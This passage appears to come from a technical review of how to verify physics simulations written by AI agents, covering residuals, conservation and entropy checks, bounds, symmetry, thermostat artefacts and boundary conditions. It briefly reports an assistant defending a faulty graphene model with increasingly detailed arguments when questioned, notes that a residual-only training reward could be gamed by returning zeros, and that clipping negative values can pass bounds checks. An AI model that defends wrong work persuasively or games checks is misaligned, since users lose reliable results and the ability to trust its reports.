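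The equation residual can also be small when the error is large. Take −u″ = f on an interval of length 1, with u fixed at 0 at both ends. If the computed solution is off by A sin(kπx), which has k half-waves along the interval, the residual is k²π²A sin(kπx). A single broad hump of error with height 0.01 leaves a residual of about 0.1, while a ripple of 30 half-waves with height 0.0001 leaves about 0.9. The rippled solution is a hundred times more accurate, but its residual is nine times larger. Differentiation amplifies short ripples much more than smooth errors that span the whole interval, and the smooth errors are also harder to notice in a plot.

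### When a residual does limit the error

An a posteriori estimate is an estimate of the error that someone computes from the finished solution. It can turn a residual into a guaranteed bound, given one more piece of information: how large an error can hide behind a residual of a given size. In the example above, every component of the error appears in the residual multiplied by at least π², so

size of error ≤ size of residual / π².

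The factor 1/π² is a stability constant. The bound holds if the computed function meets the boundary conditions and the residual is measured over the whole interval, including between mesh points.

A small change to the equation can make the constant far worse. With −u″ − 9.8u = f, which describes steady vibration close to resonance, the residual contains the broad hump multiplied by only π² − 9.8, or about 0.07, so the same residual can now hide an error about 140 times larger. An agent that applies one residual threshold to every problem cannot account for this.

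Users often want one number from a simulation, such as the lift on a wing. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) cites Becker and Rannacher's classical method, which weights the residual at each place by how strongly it affects that number. The weights come from a second simulation, which solves the adjoint problem.

For Darcy flow, the cell leftovers and edge jumps combine into a standard estimate, which GPT-4o also proposed:

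η² = Σ_K ( h_K²‖r_K‖² + Σ_e h_e‖J_e‖² ).

Here r_K is the residual inside cell K, h_K is the cell's width, and J_e is the jump in flow across an edge e of length h_e. The error in the pressure gradient is at most η times a constant that depends on the cell shapes and the rock's lowest permeability. Without a value for that constant, η still shows where to refine the mesh but doesn't give a numerical bound on the error.

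Mesh-free solvers choose their solution by making the residual small at selected points, so the residual should also be checked between those points, where it may be much larger. Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Validation-Driven Bilevel Optimization Method for Mesh-Free PDE Solvers*, therefore fit the solution at one set of points and use the residual at a separate set to choose the solver's settings. They derive error bounds from these held-out residuals, but the bounds also require the equation to satisfy a stability condition.

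### Discretising the equations a second time

Suppose an agent has to solve −u″ + u = f with u = 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, where f = 2 + x − x². The exact solution is x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.25. The agent's code leaves out the + u term, so it solves −u″ = f and gets a peak of about 0.276, roughly 10% too high. The algebraic residual still falls to zero, and refining the mesh doesn't reveal the error because the answers converge to the wrong curve.

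Mundim warns in a thesis that refinement tests can miss a dropped or altered term. The remedy given there is independent residual evaluation, which discretises the original equations again with different formulas and substitutes the finished solution into the new discrete equations.

If everything is correct, the independent residual shrinks as the mesh gets finer. For a typical second-order method with mesh spacing h, the computed solution equals the exact one plus h² times a fixed function, plus smaller terms. A second set of formulas with errors of the same order then gives a residual that also shrinks like h², so halving the spacing cuts it to about a quarter. If the code has dropped a term, the residual levels off. In the example, the computed curve satisfies −u″ = f, so putting it into −u″ + u − f leaves u, which stays near 0.276 in the middle of the interval even on a very fine mesh.

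Roughly speaking, a residual check finds places where the code departs from the equations as written. It can expose a wrong sign, a wrong factor in a derivative formula, or a matrix solver that ignores the link between the first and last points of a ring. It would also catch a loop that skips the heat source at one point of the rod, because the residual would spike there.

A check that uses a second discretisation can't find an error in the written equations, because both discretisations start from them. For example, it would have missed the faulty transport term in Chiang and He's graphene project, and it would miss a wrong conductivity in a shared input file. It could catch these errors only if the second piece of code took its equations and coefficients from the user's request.

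Agents can also lose the benefit of a second discretisation by making it too similar to the first. For the transport problem in *PDE-SHARP*, GPT-4o suggested a residual "discretized consistently with the scheme". If that means using the same formulas as the scheme, the test only recomputes the algebraic residual, which will be close to zero whether or not the formulas are right.

### What happened when researchers compared residuals with errors

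For *RSI-PDEbench*, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had both residuals and true errors for thousands of solutions from agent-written programs. The benchmark has 1,001 published cases built from 42 templates. In each case, the agent gets 256 sampled values of a field, the sources, the initial and boundary conditions, and a list of possible equations. It has to work out which equation produced the data, estimate the coefficients and write a solver. For nearly all templates, a solution passes if it is within 0.2% of a reference and satisfies the initial and boundary conditions.

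The three sets of hidden tests contained 210 cases without noise, 160 with noise half as large as the signal, and 278 with unfamiliar templates or shifted coefficients. The researchers ran each of four language models once in its developer's coding tool (Claude Code or Codex) and once in RSI-PDE, a self-improving system they built.

RSI-PDE uses residuals to narrow down candidate equations. The agent reconstructs a field from the samples, substitutes it into each candidate and keeps up to five with the smallest residuals. Residuals are only a rough guide because several equations may fit the same data and differentiation amplifies noise. In a toy example with a true viscosity of 0.01, the best residual fit gave 0.0171. The system therefore refines its choices by measuring errors against reference solutions for practice cases.

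After the runs, the evaluators computed a different residual by putting each returned solution into the true equation, using their own derivative formulas. The agents never saw this residual. It is about as good as an equation residual can be, because it uses the right equation, the right coefficients and separate code. Even so, it was sometimes smaller for the less accurate system.

| Test set and model | System | Median relative error | Median residual |
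|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | RSI-PDE | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Heavy noise, Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| | RSI-PDE | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy noise, GPT-6.1 | Codex | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | RSI-PDE | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |

With GPT-6.1 and heavy noise, RSI-PDE's median error was about 2,000 times smaller than Codex's, but its median residual was more than seven times larger. This is probably because the evaluator has to reconstruct derivatives from the grid points. On a coarse grid, a solution can be accurate to ten digits at each point and still leave a residual of 0.001, because the evaluator's formulas can't recover the derivatives any better from so few points. Lu and colleagues note that this sets a minimum residual that depends on the grid's resolution.

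The four models and three test sets give 12 such comparisons, and the median errors differ in 11 of them. In 8 of those 11, the system with the lower median residual also had the lower median error. This count is only a rough guide, because the medians cover slightly different sets of cases and come mostly from single runs.

The residual tracked the error better within a single system's results. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.38 and 0.96. For every model in both kinds of system, the median residual of failed solutions was 3 to about 550 times that of passing ones. But it would be hard to set one threshold for all of them, because on the noise-free cases the median residual was 0.0012 for GPT-5.5's passing solutions in Codex and 0.0015 for Opus 5.5's failed solutions in RSI-PDE.

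Jabbary and Ghanavati got similar results from neural networks that predict the air flow around wing sections. Unlike a simulation agent, such a network returns a flow field in one step, with no convergence log to inspect, so the equation residual is one of the few checks available. The researchers computed the residual from the time-averaged equations for turbulent flow and compared it with the known error of each prediction.

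The rank correlation was 0.61 for the strongest network and about 0.4 and 0.85 for two others. The residual was good at identifying very bad predictions. When one prediction was drawn from the worst tenth and one from the rest, the residual was higher for the one from the worst tenth about nine times in ten. Discarding the 10% of predictions with the highest residuals achieved about two thirds of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

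The residual helps identify which predictions to distrust, and in that sense the paper is right that it shows where a prediction is wrong. It is a weak guide to where the errors are within a single flow field, because the point-to-point rank correlation between residual and error was only about 0.2.

The residual was a poor guide to improving a prediction. As the researchers applied a learned correction over more iterations, the mean squared error in one velocity component fell from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62. An agent that chose between the first and last fields by taking the lower residual would have kept the worse one. The result shows only that the residual and the error can move in opposite directions, not that lowering the residual always makes a field worse.

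A small residual can hide a large error partly because even the reference solutions don't have a residual of zero. The grid used for the check is too coarse to resolve the flow fully, and the check leaves out a term for how turbulent viscosity varies from place to place. A residual below the reference's shows only that the field fits this simplified check better than the reference does. A smooth, nearly uniform stream also has a small residual, because it almost satisfies the flow equations even though it leaves out the wing's effect on the flow.

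Using the residual only to reject changes worked better. A learned corrector proposes a change, and the system accepts it only if the residual doesn't rise, halving the change up to four times if necessary. The system found an acceptable change in 99.8% of cases, and the change lowered the true error in 89% of those, by a median of 5.8%. This is consistent with the earlier result because the corrector had learned from known solutions, so its changes were already in roughly the right direction and the residual only limited their size.

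### Residuals as a training reward

The same problem comes up when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write solvers. The model writes many programs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. If the rule rewarded only small residuals, a program that returned zeros for an equation without sources would get the highest reward.

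Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, avoid this by making the residual one of three factors:

reward = V × exp(−E/T₁) × exp(−P/T₂).

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error against a reference solution that the model can't see. P measures the residual, and T₁ and T₂ set how strict each factor is. Because the factors multiply, a small residual can't make up for a wrong solution.

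P measures how far the residual of the program's solution, ρ, is from the residual of the reference solution, ρ*. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, P = |ρ − ρ*|/ρ*. The best value of ρ is therefore ρ*, and a residual half that size is penalized as much as one 1.5 times that size. The program that returns zeros has a residual of zero, so its P is 1, the same as for a program whose residual is twice the reference's. It also loses marks for its error. Computing P requires a reference solution, so an agent facing a new problem can't use it to check its own work.

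Training on eight families of equations raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on single attempts from 0 to 68%. It is less clear whether the residual factor, P, contributed. In a separate test, the pass rate rose from 58% with a reward of V alone to 71% with V times the accuracy factor, and neither reward included P. If the 68% model was trained with P, as the full formula implies, P brought no visible gain over the 71% reached without it.

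## Conservation laws, physical bounds and other invariants

A balance check tests whether whatever flows into a region either flows out or stays inside. It tests the same physics as an equation residual, but over a whole region rather than point by point. It needs no second derivatives or reference answer, so an agent can run it on almost any simulation. But many solvers satisfy this balance automatically, even when they compute the wrong flows.

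### How a balance check works

For a conserved quantity such as mass or energy, over any period of time,

change in storage = inflow − outflow + sources.

An agent can apply this rule to the whole region or to each mesh cell. Suppose dissolved salt moves along a pipe that the mesh divides into three cells. The flows, in grams per second, might be as follows.

| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell | Whole pipe |
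|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flows in | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Flows out | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the stored salt changes at the rates in the last row, every balance closes. The flows between cells cancel in the total, because whatever leaves one cell enters the next. A global check therefore tests only the flows at the ends of the pipe and the total stored, and errors in different cells can offset each other. A cell-by-cell check also shows which cell has the problem.

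Balance checks are good at finding unfinished solver iterations, leaks and missing sources. In the heated rod, a loop that skipped the heat source at one point would fail the check, because less heat would leave through the ends than the source should supply. In Chiang and He's graphene project, one attempted repair combined densities from cell centres with flow rates from cell faces, which produced a 4.4% error in the mass balance.

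### Why wrong flows can balance

Suppose a bug changes the flow between the second and third cells from 4.5 to 40 grams per second. The second cell then loses 36 grams per second and the third gains 37, but the pipe as a whole still gains 2. Each cell's change in stored salt also matches its flows, because the solver used the wrong flow to update the stored salt.

Finite-volume methods, which many fluid-flow programs use, compute one flux for each face, subtract it from the cell on one side and add it to the cell on the other. Abgrall (2017), in *Some remarks about conservation for residual distribution schemes*, sets two conditions for such a flux. The flux out of one cell must equal the flux into its neighbour, and when the solution is the same on both sides of the face, the flux must equal the one in the governing equations. The first condition is enough to make the balance close, so a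 wrong formula that breaks only the second will pass a balance check.

An agent can strengthen the check by recomputing the flows from the physics in the request. In the rod with the wrong conductivity, the balance held only because it used the solver's own k. With the requested k = 1, the same temperature slopes give a flow of 2 at each end, so only 4 of the 8 units of heat leave and the balance fails. But recomputed flows can cause false alarms. Abgrall shows that standard finite-element methods also conserve locally, but only with specially constructed fluxes. An agent that gets the flows by differentiating a finite-element solution may therefore find an imbalance in a run that does conserve.

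### A jump that conserves everything and is still wrong

Even correct fluxes and an exact balance don't guarantee the right solution. A small example is Burgers' equation without viscosity,

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0,

in which u is both the conserved quantity and the speed at which it travels. Let u start at −1 to the left of x = 0 and at +1 to the right, on the interval from −2 to 2. The left half moves left and the right half moves right, so a gap opens between them. In the physical solution a smooth ramp, u = x/t, fills the gap from x = −t to x = t. Mathematicians call it a rarefaction fan.

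Suppose a solver leaves the jump frozen at x = 0 instead. The flux u²/2 is ½ on both sides of the jump and at both ends, so nothing accumulates anywhere and every balance closes exactly. But at t = 1 the true solution is u = x between −1 and 1, and the integrated absolute error is

2 ∫₀¹ (1 − x) dx = 1.

The frozen jump also satisfies the equation as a weak solution, a type of solution that can contain jumps. According to course notes from Stanford University, the Lax–Wendroff theorem guarantees that if a conservative method with consistent fluxes converges, it converges to a weak solution. There may be more than one weak solution, so the method could still converge to the wrong one.

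An entropy condition picks out the physical one. For this equation u²/2 can serve as the entropy, and multiplying the equation by u gives its balance for smooth solutions:

∂(u²/2)/∂t + ∂(u³/3)/∂x = 0.

At a jump, the left side may be negative but never positive. The sign convention is the reverse of the thermodynamic one, so physical jumps destroy this entropy and nothing may create it. The entropy flux is ⅓ outward at both x = 2 and x = −2, so ⅔ leaves the region between them per unit time.

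| At t = 1 | Frozen jump | Physical solution |
|---|---|---|
| Total of u | 0 | 0 |
| Net inflow of u | 0 | 0 |
| Range of u | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Total of u²/2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Total of u²/2 that the outflow allows | at most 4/3 | at most 4/3 |

In the physical solution, the total entropy falls from 2 to 4/3, and the drop exactly equals the outflow through the ends. The frozen jump keeps its total at 2 while ⅔ per unit time flows out through the ends, so it must be creating entropy at x = 0. An agent has to include the outflow to detect this creation. The frozen jump would pass a check that the total never rises, because its total stays constant.

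Established methods do produce this error. Philip Roe's solver, widely used for high-speed gas flow, estimates the wave speed at each face from the values on both sides. For Burgers' equation the estimate is the average of the two values. Between −1 and +1 that average is 0, so the method adds no smoothing there and the jump never moves. *Philip L. Roe, the British Scientist. The Cranfield Years and Beyond* (2026) reports that Roe noted the limitation in the original work and that several groups have since published corrections, known as entropy fixes. In gas flow the problem arises where the flow passes through the speed of sound.

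Refining the mesh may not reveal the error. If an agent doubles the number of cells from 60 to 120 and then 240, x = 0 always falls on a face between two cells, and all three runs give exactly the same wrong answer. With 61 cells, the middle cell starts with a value of 0 and the solution begins to spread. Clawpack's *Entropy Fix Examples with Burger's Eqn*, which accompanies a textbook on finite-volume methods, suggests the same change from 60 to 61 cells for a similar problem and notes that it leads to a different weak solution. Adding a little viscosity can also reveal the error because, as course notes from Uppsala University point out, any amount above zero smooths the step into a fan.

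Longer time steps can make the problem more common. In *Large time step TVD schemes for hyperbolic conservation laws* (2015), a version of Roe's method for long time steps broke a spreading wave into several false jumps. An agent that lengthens the time step to save computing time could therefore introduce an error that a mass balance check would not reveal.

Some agents combine the two kinds of check. For its iron–chromium run, *AutoMOOSE* reports a relative mass drift of 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ and a free energy that fell throughout, as it should when an alloy separates. But the free energy would also fall if the atoms moved at the wrong rate.

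### Bounds

Some quantities have fixed limits. A density can't be negative, and a mass fraction has to lie between 0 and 1. In steady heat conduction without sources, no interior point can be hotter than the hottest part of the boundary. Fixed code can test such limits in every cell with little computation.

Bounds are most useful for catching numerical instability. In one of Chiang and He's model versions, a moving front of methane overshot by about 13.5% because the time step was too long. In a later version, a crude update rule let the share of copper covered by graphene rise above 1. Park and colleagues use a similar check in Paimon, where fixed code tests after each subtask for pairs of atoms less than 0.55 ångströms apart, closer than real atoms would be.

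An agent can also make a simulation pass a bounds check by resetting every negative value to 0, without fixing the underlying error. If two cells of equal size hold 0.3 and −0.1, the reset raises their total from 0.2 to 0.3. A mass balance would detect this change, so the two checks are worth running together.

Physical bounds do little to catch wrong answers of a plausible size. In Park and colleagues' staged tests of lithium diffusivity, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed it even though they reported a value within a factor of two of the reference. A plausible-range check would have accepted nearly all of them. After the team added a committee of language models to review the agents' work, the share fell to 7.5%. The reviewers could read the analysis scripts, which contain information missing from the final number.

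### Symmetry and scaling

A symmetry check compares two runs. If an agent mirrors the geometry and the inflow, the result should be the mirror image of the original. Similarly, in linear elasticity, doubling the load should double every displacement. Software engineers call these known links between inputs and outputs metamorphic relations. They are useful because an agent can check them without knowing the correct result of either run.

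Symmetry and scaling tests, which compare two related runs, can catch an axis that the code treats differently from the others or a boundary condition applied on the wrong side, but they miss errors that affect both runs equally. For example, a simulation of a heated rod with the wrong conductivity passes a scaling test because doubling the heat source still doubles the peak temperature. A solution to Burgers' equation that keeps a stationary jump where a rarefaction fan should form also passes a mirror-symmetry test, because the jump and the fan have the same symmetry.

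An agent also has to know when a symmetry applies. In flow past a round cylinder, a common test case, the wake sways from side to side above a modest speed even though the setup is symmetric. A check that requires symmetric flow at every moment would reject a correct simulation. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) addresses this by recording each relation with the conditions under which it is valid. The paper tests learned models of cylinder flow and explicitly does not claim that language models can identify valid relations on their own.

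A simulation can also impose a symmetry that the real system lacks. Early versions of the graphene model were symmetric around the tube's axis, but the copper foil sits off the axis. No symmetry check could have found this error because the mesh allowed only symmetric solutions. The researcher had to rebuild the model at the last stage.

### A causality check that separated two similar models

An effect can't come before its cause. Ordinary simulations satisfy this automatically because they compute each time step from earlier ones. A surrogate, a model trained to predict a simulation's result directly, may receive the whole loading history at once and can learn to use later loads to predict earlier states.

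In *Physics-Audited Agentic Discovery in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026), language-model agents searched for surrogate models in solid mechanics. The workflow measured each candidate's error and also tested whether its predictions met physical requirements, including boundary conditions, superposition (the effects of two loads add up), scaling with stiffness, and causality.

In an example where the load varied over time, a search guided by error alone and an audited workflow chose surrogates with similar mean errors. The audited workflow's surrogate passed a strict causality check, but the other failed because its predictions for a given time depended on loads applied later.

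Two loading histories that are identical up to time t and differ afterwards must give the same response up to t. Any difference in the response up to t is an error, and it can be measured without a reference solution. Mean error can easily miss this problem if the future loads in the test data resemble those in the training data, because a model that wrongly uses future loads to predict earlier responses can still predict well.

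The workflow also searches for inputs that badly violate the requirements, which is a stronger test than checking typical cases. But the benefit depends on the problem. In a second example, with a static load, the common checks didn't distinguish between the models from the two searches because both passed. The paper also makes clear that passing means only that a model satisfied the listed requirements.

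### The flying ice cube

*MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run molecular dynamics simulations, lists energy and momentum conservation among the conditions for a valid run, along with a time step shorter than the fastest vibration. But many of these simulations use a thermostat, a rule that adds or removes energy to hold the temperature constant. Total energy then need not stay constant, so an agent may check the temperature instead.

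A simulation can have the right temperature but the wrong motion, because temperature is calculated from the total kinetic energy of the atoms, regardless of how that energy is divided. The equipartition theorem gives the correct division. A molecule of two atoms can travel in three directions, rotate in two ways and vibrate in one, and each of these six kinds of motion should have an average kinetic energy of ½k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The averages should therefore be 3/2 k_BT for travel, k_BT for rotation and 1/2 k_BT for vibration.

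The popular Berendsen thermostat multiplies all velocities by a common factor at every step, slightly above 1 if the system is too cold and slightly below 1 if it is too hot. Over many vibration cycles, this moves energy from a molecule's vibration to its travel through space. When a bond is at full stretch, its vibrational energy is stored in the bond and the molecule looks cold, so the thermostat speeds up the remaining motion, which is mainly travel. When the atoms rush back together, the molecule looks hot, so the thermostat slows both the vibration and the travel.

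In the extreme case, called the "flying ice cube", the molecules stop vibrating and drift through space together. Braun, Moosavi and Smit (2018), in *Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms*, reproduced the effect with a single ethane molecule moving along a line, where all the kinetic energy ended up in translation. With 50 ethane molecules at 350 kelvin, the Berendsen thermostat put too much energy into translation and rotation and too little into vibration. The simulation held the total momentum at zero throughout, so a momentum check would have passed.

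Shortening the time step didn't correct the Berendsen results either. Switching to a thermostat that draws its target energy at random from the correct distribution, instead of always using the average, did correct them. The direct check is to calculate the energy in each kind of motion and compare it with its share of k_BT.

The error can change scientific conclusions. An often-cited study found that benzene spreads ten times faster through a porous crystal called MOF-5 if the simulation holds the crystal rigid. Braun and colleagues obtained the same result with the Berendsen thermostat, but the difference disappeared with two other thermostats. The original study used what was then the default thermostat in its software. An agent that copies defaults or old input files can repeat such a mistake without receiving a warning.

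Measuring the energy shares in each new kind of simulation is safer than relying on a list of approved thermostats alone. Braun and colleagues found the correct shares with the Nosé–Hoover thermostat in their simulation of 50 molecules, although *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016) had named it as a cause of the effect. *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* (2026), which uses a neural network to take much longer time steps than usual, reports distorted structures with the same thermostat. The paper attributes similar distortions in other long-step models to unequal energy shares between types of atom.

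### The graphene-deposition study

In Chiang and He's project, an electrical engineer with no training in fluid flow set criteria of this kind in advance. The engineer worked on the model in April and May 2026. GPT and Claude wrote the MOOSE files, but the engineer ran them and decided whether each result met the criteria. The case study covered one person, one problem and one attempt at each combination of assistant and instructions.

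When the researcher asked for the whole model in one prompt, no version converged. The main experiment therefore added the physics in six stages, each with a criterion fixed beforehand.

| Stage | Physics added | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 kelvin at both ends of the tube, 1,273 in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane, without reactions | Methane fraction stays uniform |
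| 3 | Gas flow | Centreline speed is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Methane in the expanding gas | Mass error below 1%; methane uniform without reactions |
| 6 | Graphene growth | Coverage between 0 and 1; methane flows balance within 0.3%; stage 5 returns when reactions are off |

The assistants' transport term, ∇·(uY) instead of ∇·(ρuY), makes methane seem to disappear where the gas is hot. In flow along a tube without diffusion, conservation of gas keeps density times velocity, ρu, constant. The correct term also keeps ρuY constant, so the methane fraction Y doesn't change. The faulty term keeps uY constant instead, so Y falls to 24% of its inlet value where the hot gas moves 4.2 times faster, then recovers when the gas cools. A methane balance that uses the solver's own flux, uY, would close perfectly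 and miss the error.

In the actual simulations, the false loss was about 0.7% around the foil in one version. In another, where methane moved almost entirely by diffusion, it reached 73% across much of the heated zone.

Switching the reactions off exposes both, because the methane fraction should then be uniform and any dip is false. Chiang and He recommend rejecting a model if the methane fraction differs by more than 0.01% between inlet and outlet in this test. Comparing the highest and lowest values anywhere in the tube would be safer, because in the simple flow above, the dip disappears before the outlet. After the researcher changed the model to use equations that conserve ρY, the difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01%.

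GPT set the inlet speed to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The simulation still met the stage 3 criterion, which used the ratio of centreline speed to inlet speed, because that ratio is the same for any inlet speed. The later criteria were also ratios, percentages or limits, so none could detect a flow that was four times too fast everywhere. The error lasted through thirteen more prompts, until someone recalculated the speed.

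The inlet velocity takes a minute to calculate. The gas supply is 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute at standard conditions. At the furnace's low pressure and 300 kelvin, the gas expands about 1,040 times, and dividing the expanded flow rate by the tube's cross-section gives 3.45 metres per second. The same calculation at 1,273 kelvin gives 14.6 metres per second, so GPT probably used the furnace temperature instead of the inlet temperature, although Chiang and He don't identify a cause.

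**The coverage error.** At stage 6, a separate equation tracks the share of the copper that graphene covers, θ. Methane adds graphene at a rate that includes the factor 1 − θ, since it can grow only on bare copper, and hydrogen removes some of it. Claude's model went through three faulty revisions, even though the researcher had supplied guidance from the literature:

- The first left out the factor 1 − θ and the removal by hydrogen.
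- The second placed the reaction on an internal boundary where it had no effect, and used a fixed methane value instead of the local one.
- The third reached a coverage of 0.985 after half a second, which the paper puts at about 200 times too fast.

The third revision converged, kept θ between 0 and 1, and balanced mass almost to rounding error. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it with increasingly detailed arguments, as it had the earlier versions. It argued that the reaction was slow compared with the movement of gas, so the methane level should hardly change.

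The argument was persuasive because that is also true of the correct model. Based on the paper's figures, the reaction in the corrected Claude model consumes only about 0.07% of the incoming methane. The 0.3% tolerance on the methane balance was about four times that amount, so a model in which no methane reacted would have passed. GPT's models had this problem. In one, an error in the density formula almost stopped the reaction, and GPT explained the unchanged methane in the same way. The researcher found the error by making the copper foil artificially thick.

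Slow methane consumption also can't be used to predict how fast the copper should fill up. Chiang and He recommend estimating the fill time by dividing the amount of carbon in a full layer by the deposition rate, and rejecting any model that fills up more than ten times faster. They estimate about 100 seconds. The values they print for one of GPT's models give nearly 900 seconds, so the error may have been even larger than a factor of 200, but the check would catch it either way. A tighter upper bound on θ would also have caught the error, because with the correct rates θ levels off at 0.950 and never reaches 0.985.

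It isn't clear which defect caused the fast growth. The main text attributes it to an inverted density formula, but an appendix lists the same inversion as having nearly stopped the reaction. A person found the defects by comparing the equations term by term with published ones.

For half of the attempts, the researcher gave the assistants four instructions from published work, including the correct transport term.

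| | GPT without | GPT with | Claude without | Claude with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts, stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| All prompts | 36 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

Most of the saving came at stage 6, where GPT's work took about an hour instead of four and a half, and much less of it went on debugging. Some of this is unsurprising, since one of the assistants' instructions contained the answer to the methane problem. The same researcher also made all the attempts, may have learned from one to the next, and switched to a newer version of GPT partway through.

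The wording also mattered. The literature summary mentioned that hydrogen removes graphene, but the researcher hadn't made it an instruction, and Claude's first version left out the removal. Even a direct instruction wasn't always enough. Claude was told to conserve methane in the expanding gas but still omitted the density from the diffusion term.

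## Checking the boundary conditions and equations against the request

Software can now do part of the term-by-term comparison that exposed the defects in the graphene model, but it needs a statement of the problem the user intended. The same is true of checking boundary conditions, which agents often get wrong and the most common test barely covers.

### Kinds of boundary condition

A simulation might model a wall 0.1 metres thick with a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per kelvin. The wall's inner face is at 100 °C and the air outside is at 20 °C. The result depends on the boundary condition set at the outer face.

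| Condition at the outer face | What it prescribes | Outer face settles at | Heat loss (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Temperature is 20 °C | 20 °C | 800 |
| Fixed flux | No heat passes | 100 °C | 0 |
| Mixed | Heat loss is 10 × (T − 20) | 60 °C | 400 |

Textbooks call these Dirichlet, Neumann and Robin conditions. In the mixed case, the wall conducts 10 × (100 − T) to the outer face and the air carries away 10 × (T − 20). These are equal when T is 60 °C. A fourth kind, the periodic condition, joins two opposite edges so that whatever leaves through one enters through the other. It lets a small box represent a large, repeating material.

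*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a language model confusing two types of boundary condition. The request was for convective cooling, a mixed condition, with surroundings at 20 kelvin, but the model fixed the surface itself at 20 kelvin. The simulation converged without an error message, but temperatures near that surface were wrong by about 80 kelvin.

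### The usual tests

In *Agentic Symbolic Search* (2026), agents look for formulas that approximately solve an equation. The evaluation compares each formula with the prescribed value or flux at the boundary. For a periodic condition, it compares the formula at the two edges that the condition joins. A formula can fail this check because nothing forces it to satisfy the conditions.

For problems that change with time, the evaluation also compares the formula at time zero with the starting field, u₀. It then checks whether the formula starts to change in the right way. If the equation is ∂u/∂t = F(u), then over a short time h

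(u(x, h) − u(x, 0)) / h ≈ F(u₀).

A formula that never changes can match the starting field exactly, but it fails this second check if the field should be evolving.

Another test compares the initial values with the boundary condition at the edge, where both apply. If a wall starts at 20 °C throughout and the simulation holds one face at 100 °C, the two values differ at time zero. That may be a mistake, or the user may want to know what happens when the face suddenly heats up. One of Song and colleagues' problems has a similar mismatch, with a concentration that starts at 10 everywhere and is held at 0 at one end. An agent that finds a mismatch should therefore reread the request rather than reject the run.

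An agent can also count the boundary and initial conditions. A heat conduction problem needs one condition at every point of the boundary, plus a starting temperature if the problem changes with time. In a steady problem, at least one boundary condition must involve the temperature itself. If they all prescribe fluxes, raising the temperature by 10 degrees everywhere gives another valid solution. Counting the conditions the solver applies won't reveal a forgotten one, because finite-element programs such as MOOSE normally treat an edge with no specified condition as insulated.

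Counting the boundary conditions also doesn't reveal whether they are in the wrong place. *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this mistake is frequent. In one task, the left and top edges needed fixed values, and the right and bottom edges needed fixed fluxes. The agent put fixed values on the top and bottom and fixed fluxes on the left and right, so it had the correct number of each.

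### Why reading back an imposed value is circular

Most mesh-based solvers write a fixed value straight into the equations for the boundary points. If the agent in the wall example sets the outer face to 20 °C and then reads 20 °C from the results, it has confirmed only that the solver applied the value, not that the value was right. The air was at 20 °C, but the face should have settled at 60 °C. The check passes even though the computed heat loss is twice what it should be.

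Reading values back can reveal that a later line in the file replaced the condition. It is a stronger test of fluxes, which finite-element solvers match only approximately, so the computed flux should approach the prescribed one as the mesh gets finer. But the agent is still comparing the result with its own file, which is how GPT's wrong inlet speed passed in Chiang and He's project.

### Taking the expected values from the request

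Comparing a simulation's settings with the request is informative when the expected values come from outside the agent's code. In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write programs for OrcaFlex, which simulates mooring lines, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. After each run, their verifier reopens the saved model and compares its settings with the task's parameters.

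The team inspected 100 generated programs by hand and found 48 correct and 52 wrong. Checking only that a program ran would have accepted 22 of the wrong ones. Adding the comparison of settings reduced this to 6. These 6 built the right model but extracted the wrong result, such as a force with the wrong sign, and a further check of the outputs caught them all.

One benchmark task was to lower a 65-tonne load to the seabed. The program used lines 55 millimetres thick instead of 70, with little more than half the required stiffness. It ran to completion, but the load touched down almost a second early and the peak contact force was 37% too high.

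The full verifier also accepted all 48 correct programs. It caught all 22 wrong programs that ran, which were the only real test of its ability to detect errors, but with so few programs its true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. The verifier also had a list of the correct parameters for every task, which an agent would have to work out itself from a user's few sentences.

Taverniers and colleagues put seven faults into GEOS input files and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Five runs crashed or failed the physics checks, but two passed. In one of these, the solid rock had a negative density, which the disabled checks would have rejected. In the other, the layer that seals the reservoir had the permeability of the storage rock below it. That value is realistic for rock, so a list of sensible ranges would not catch the error, and only comparing each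 layer with the request can reveal it.

Often the request doesn't specify the value being checked. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, asked a language model to simulate a cube under compression, without specifying its dimensions, material or supports. The model returned a script for a steel cube with 10-millimetre sides and a fully fixed base. MarkovSim, their agent system, responded to the same request by asking questions, including whether the base should be fully fixed or free to spread sideways, which changes how the cube deforms. Either choice might pass a check that the cube has enough supports.

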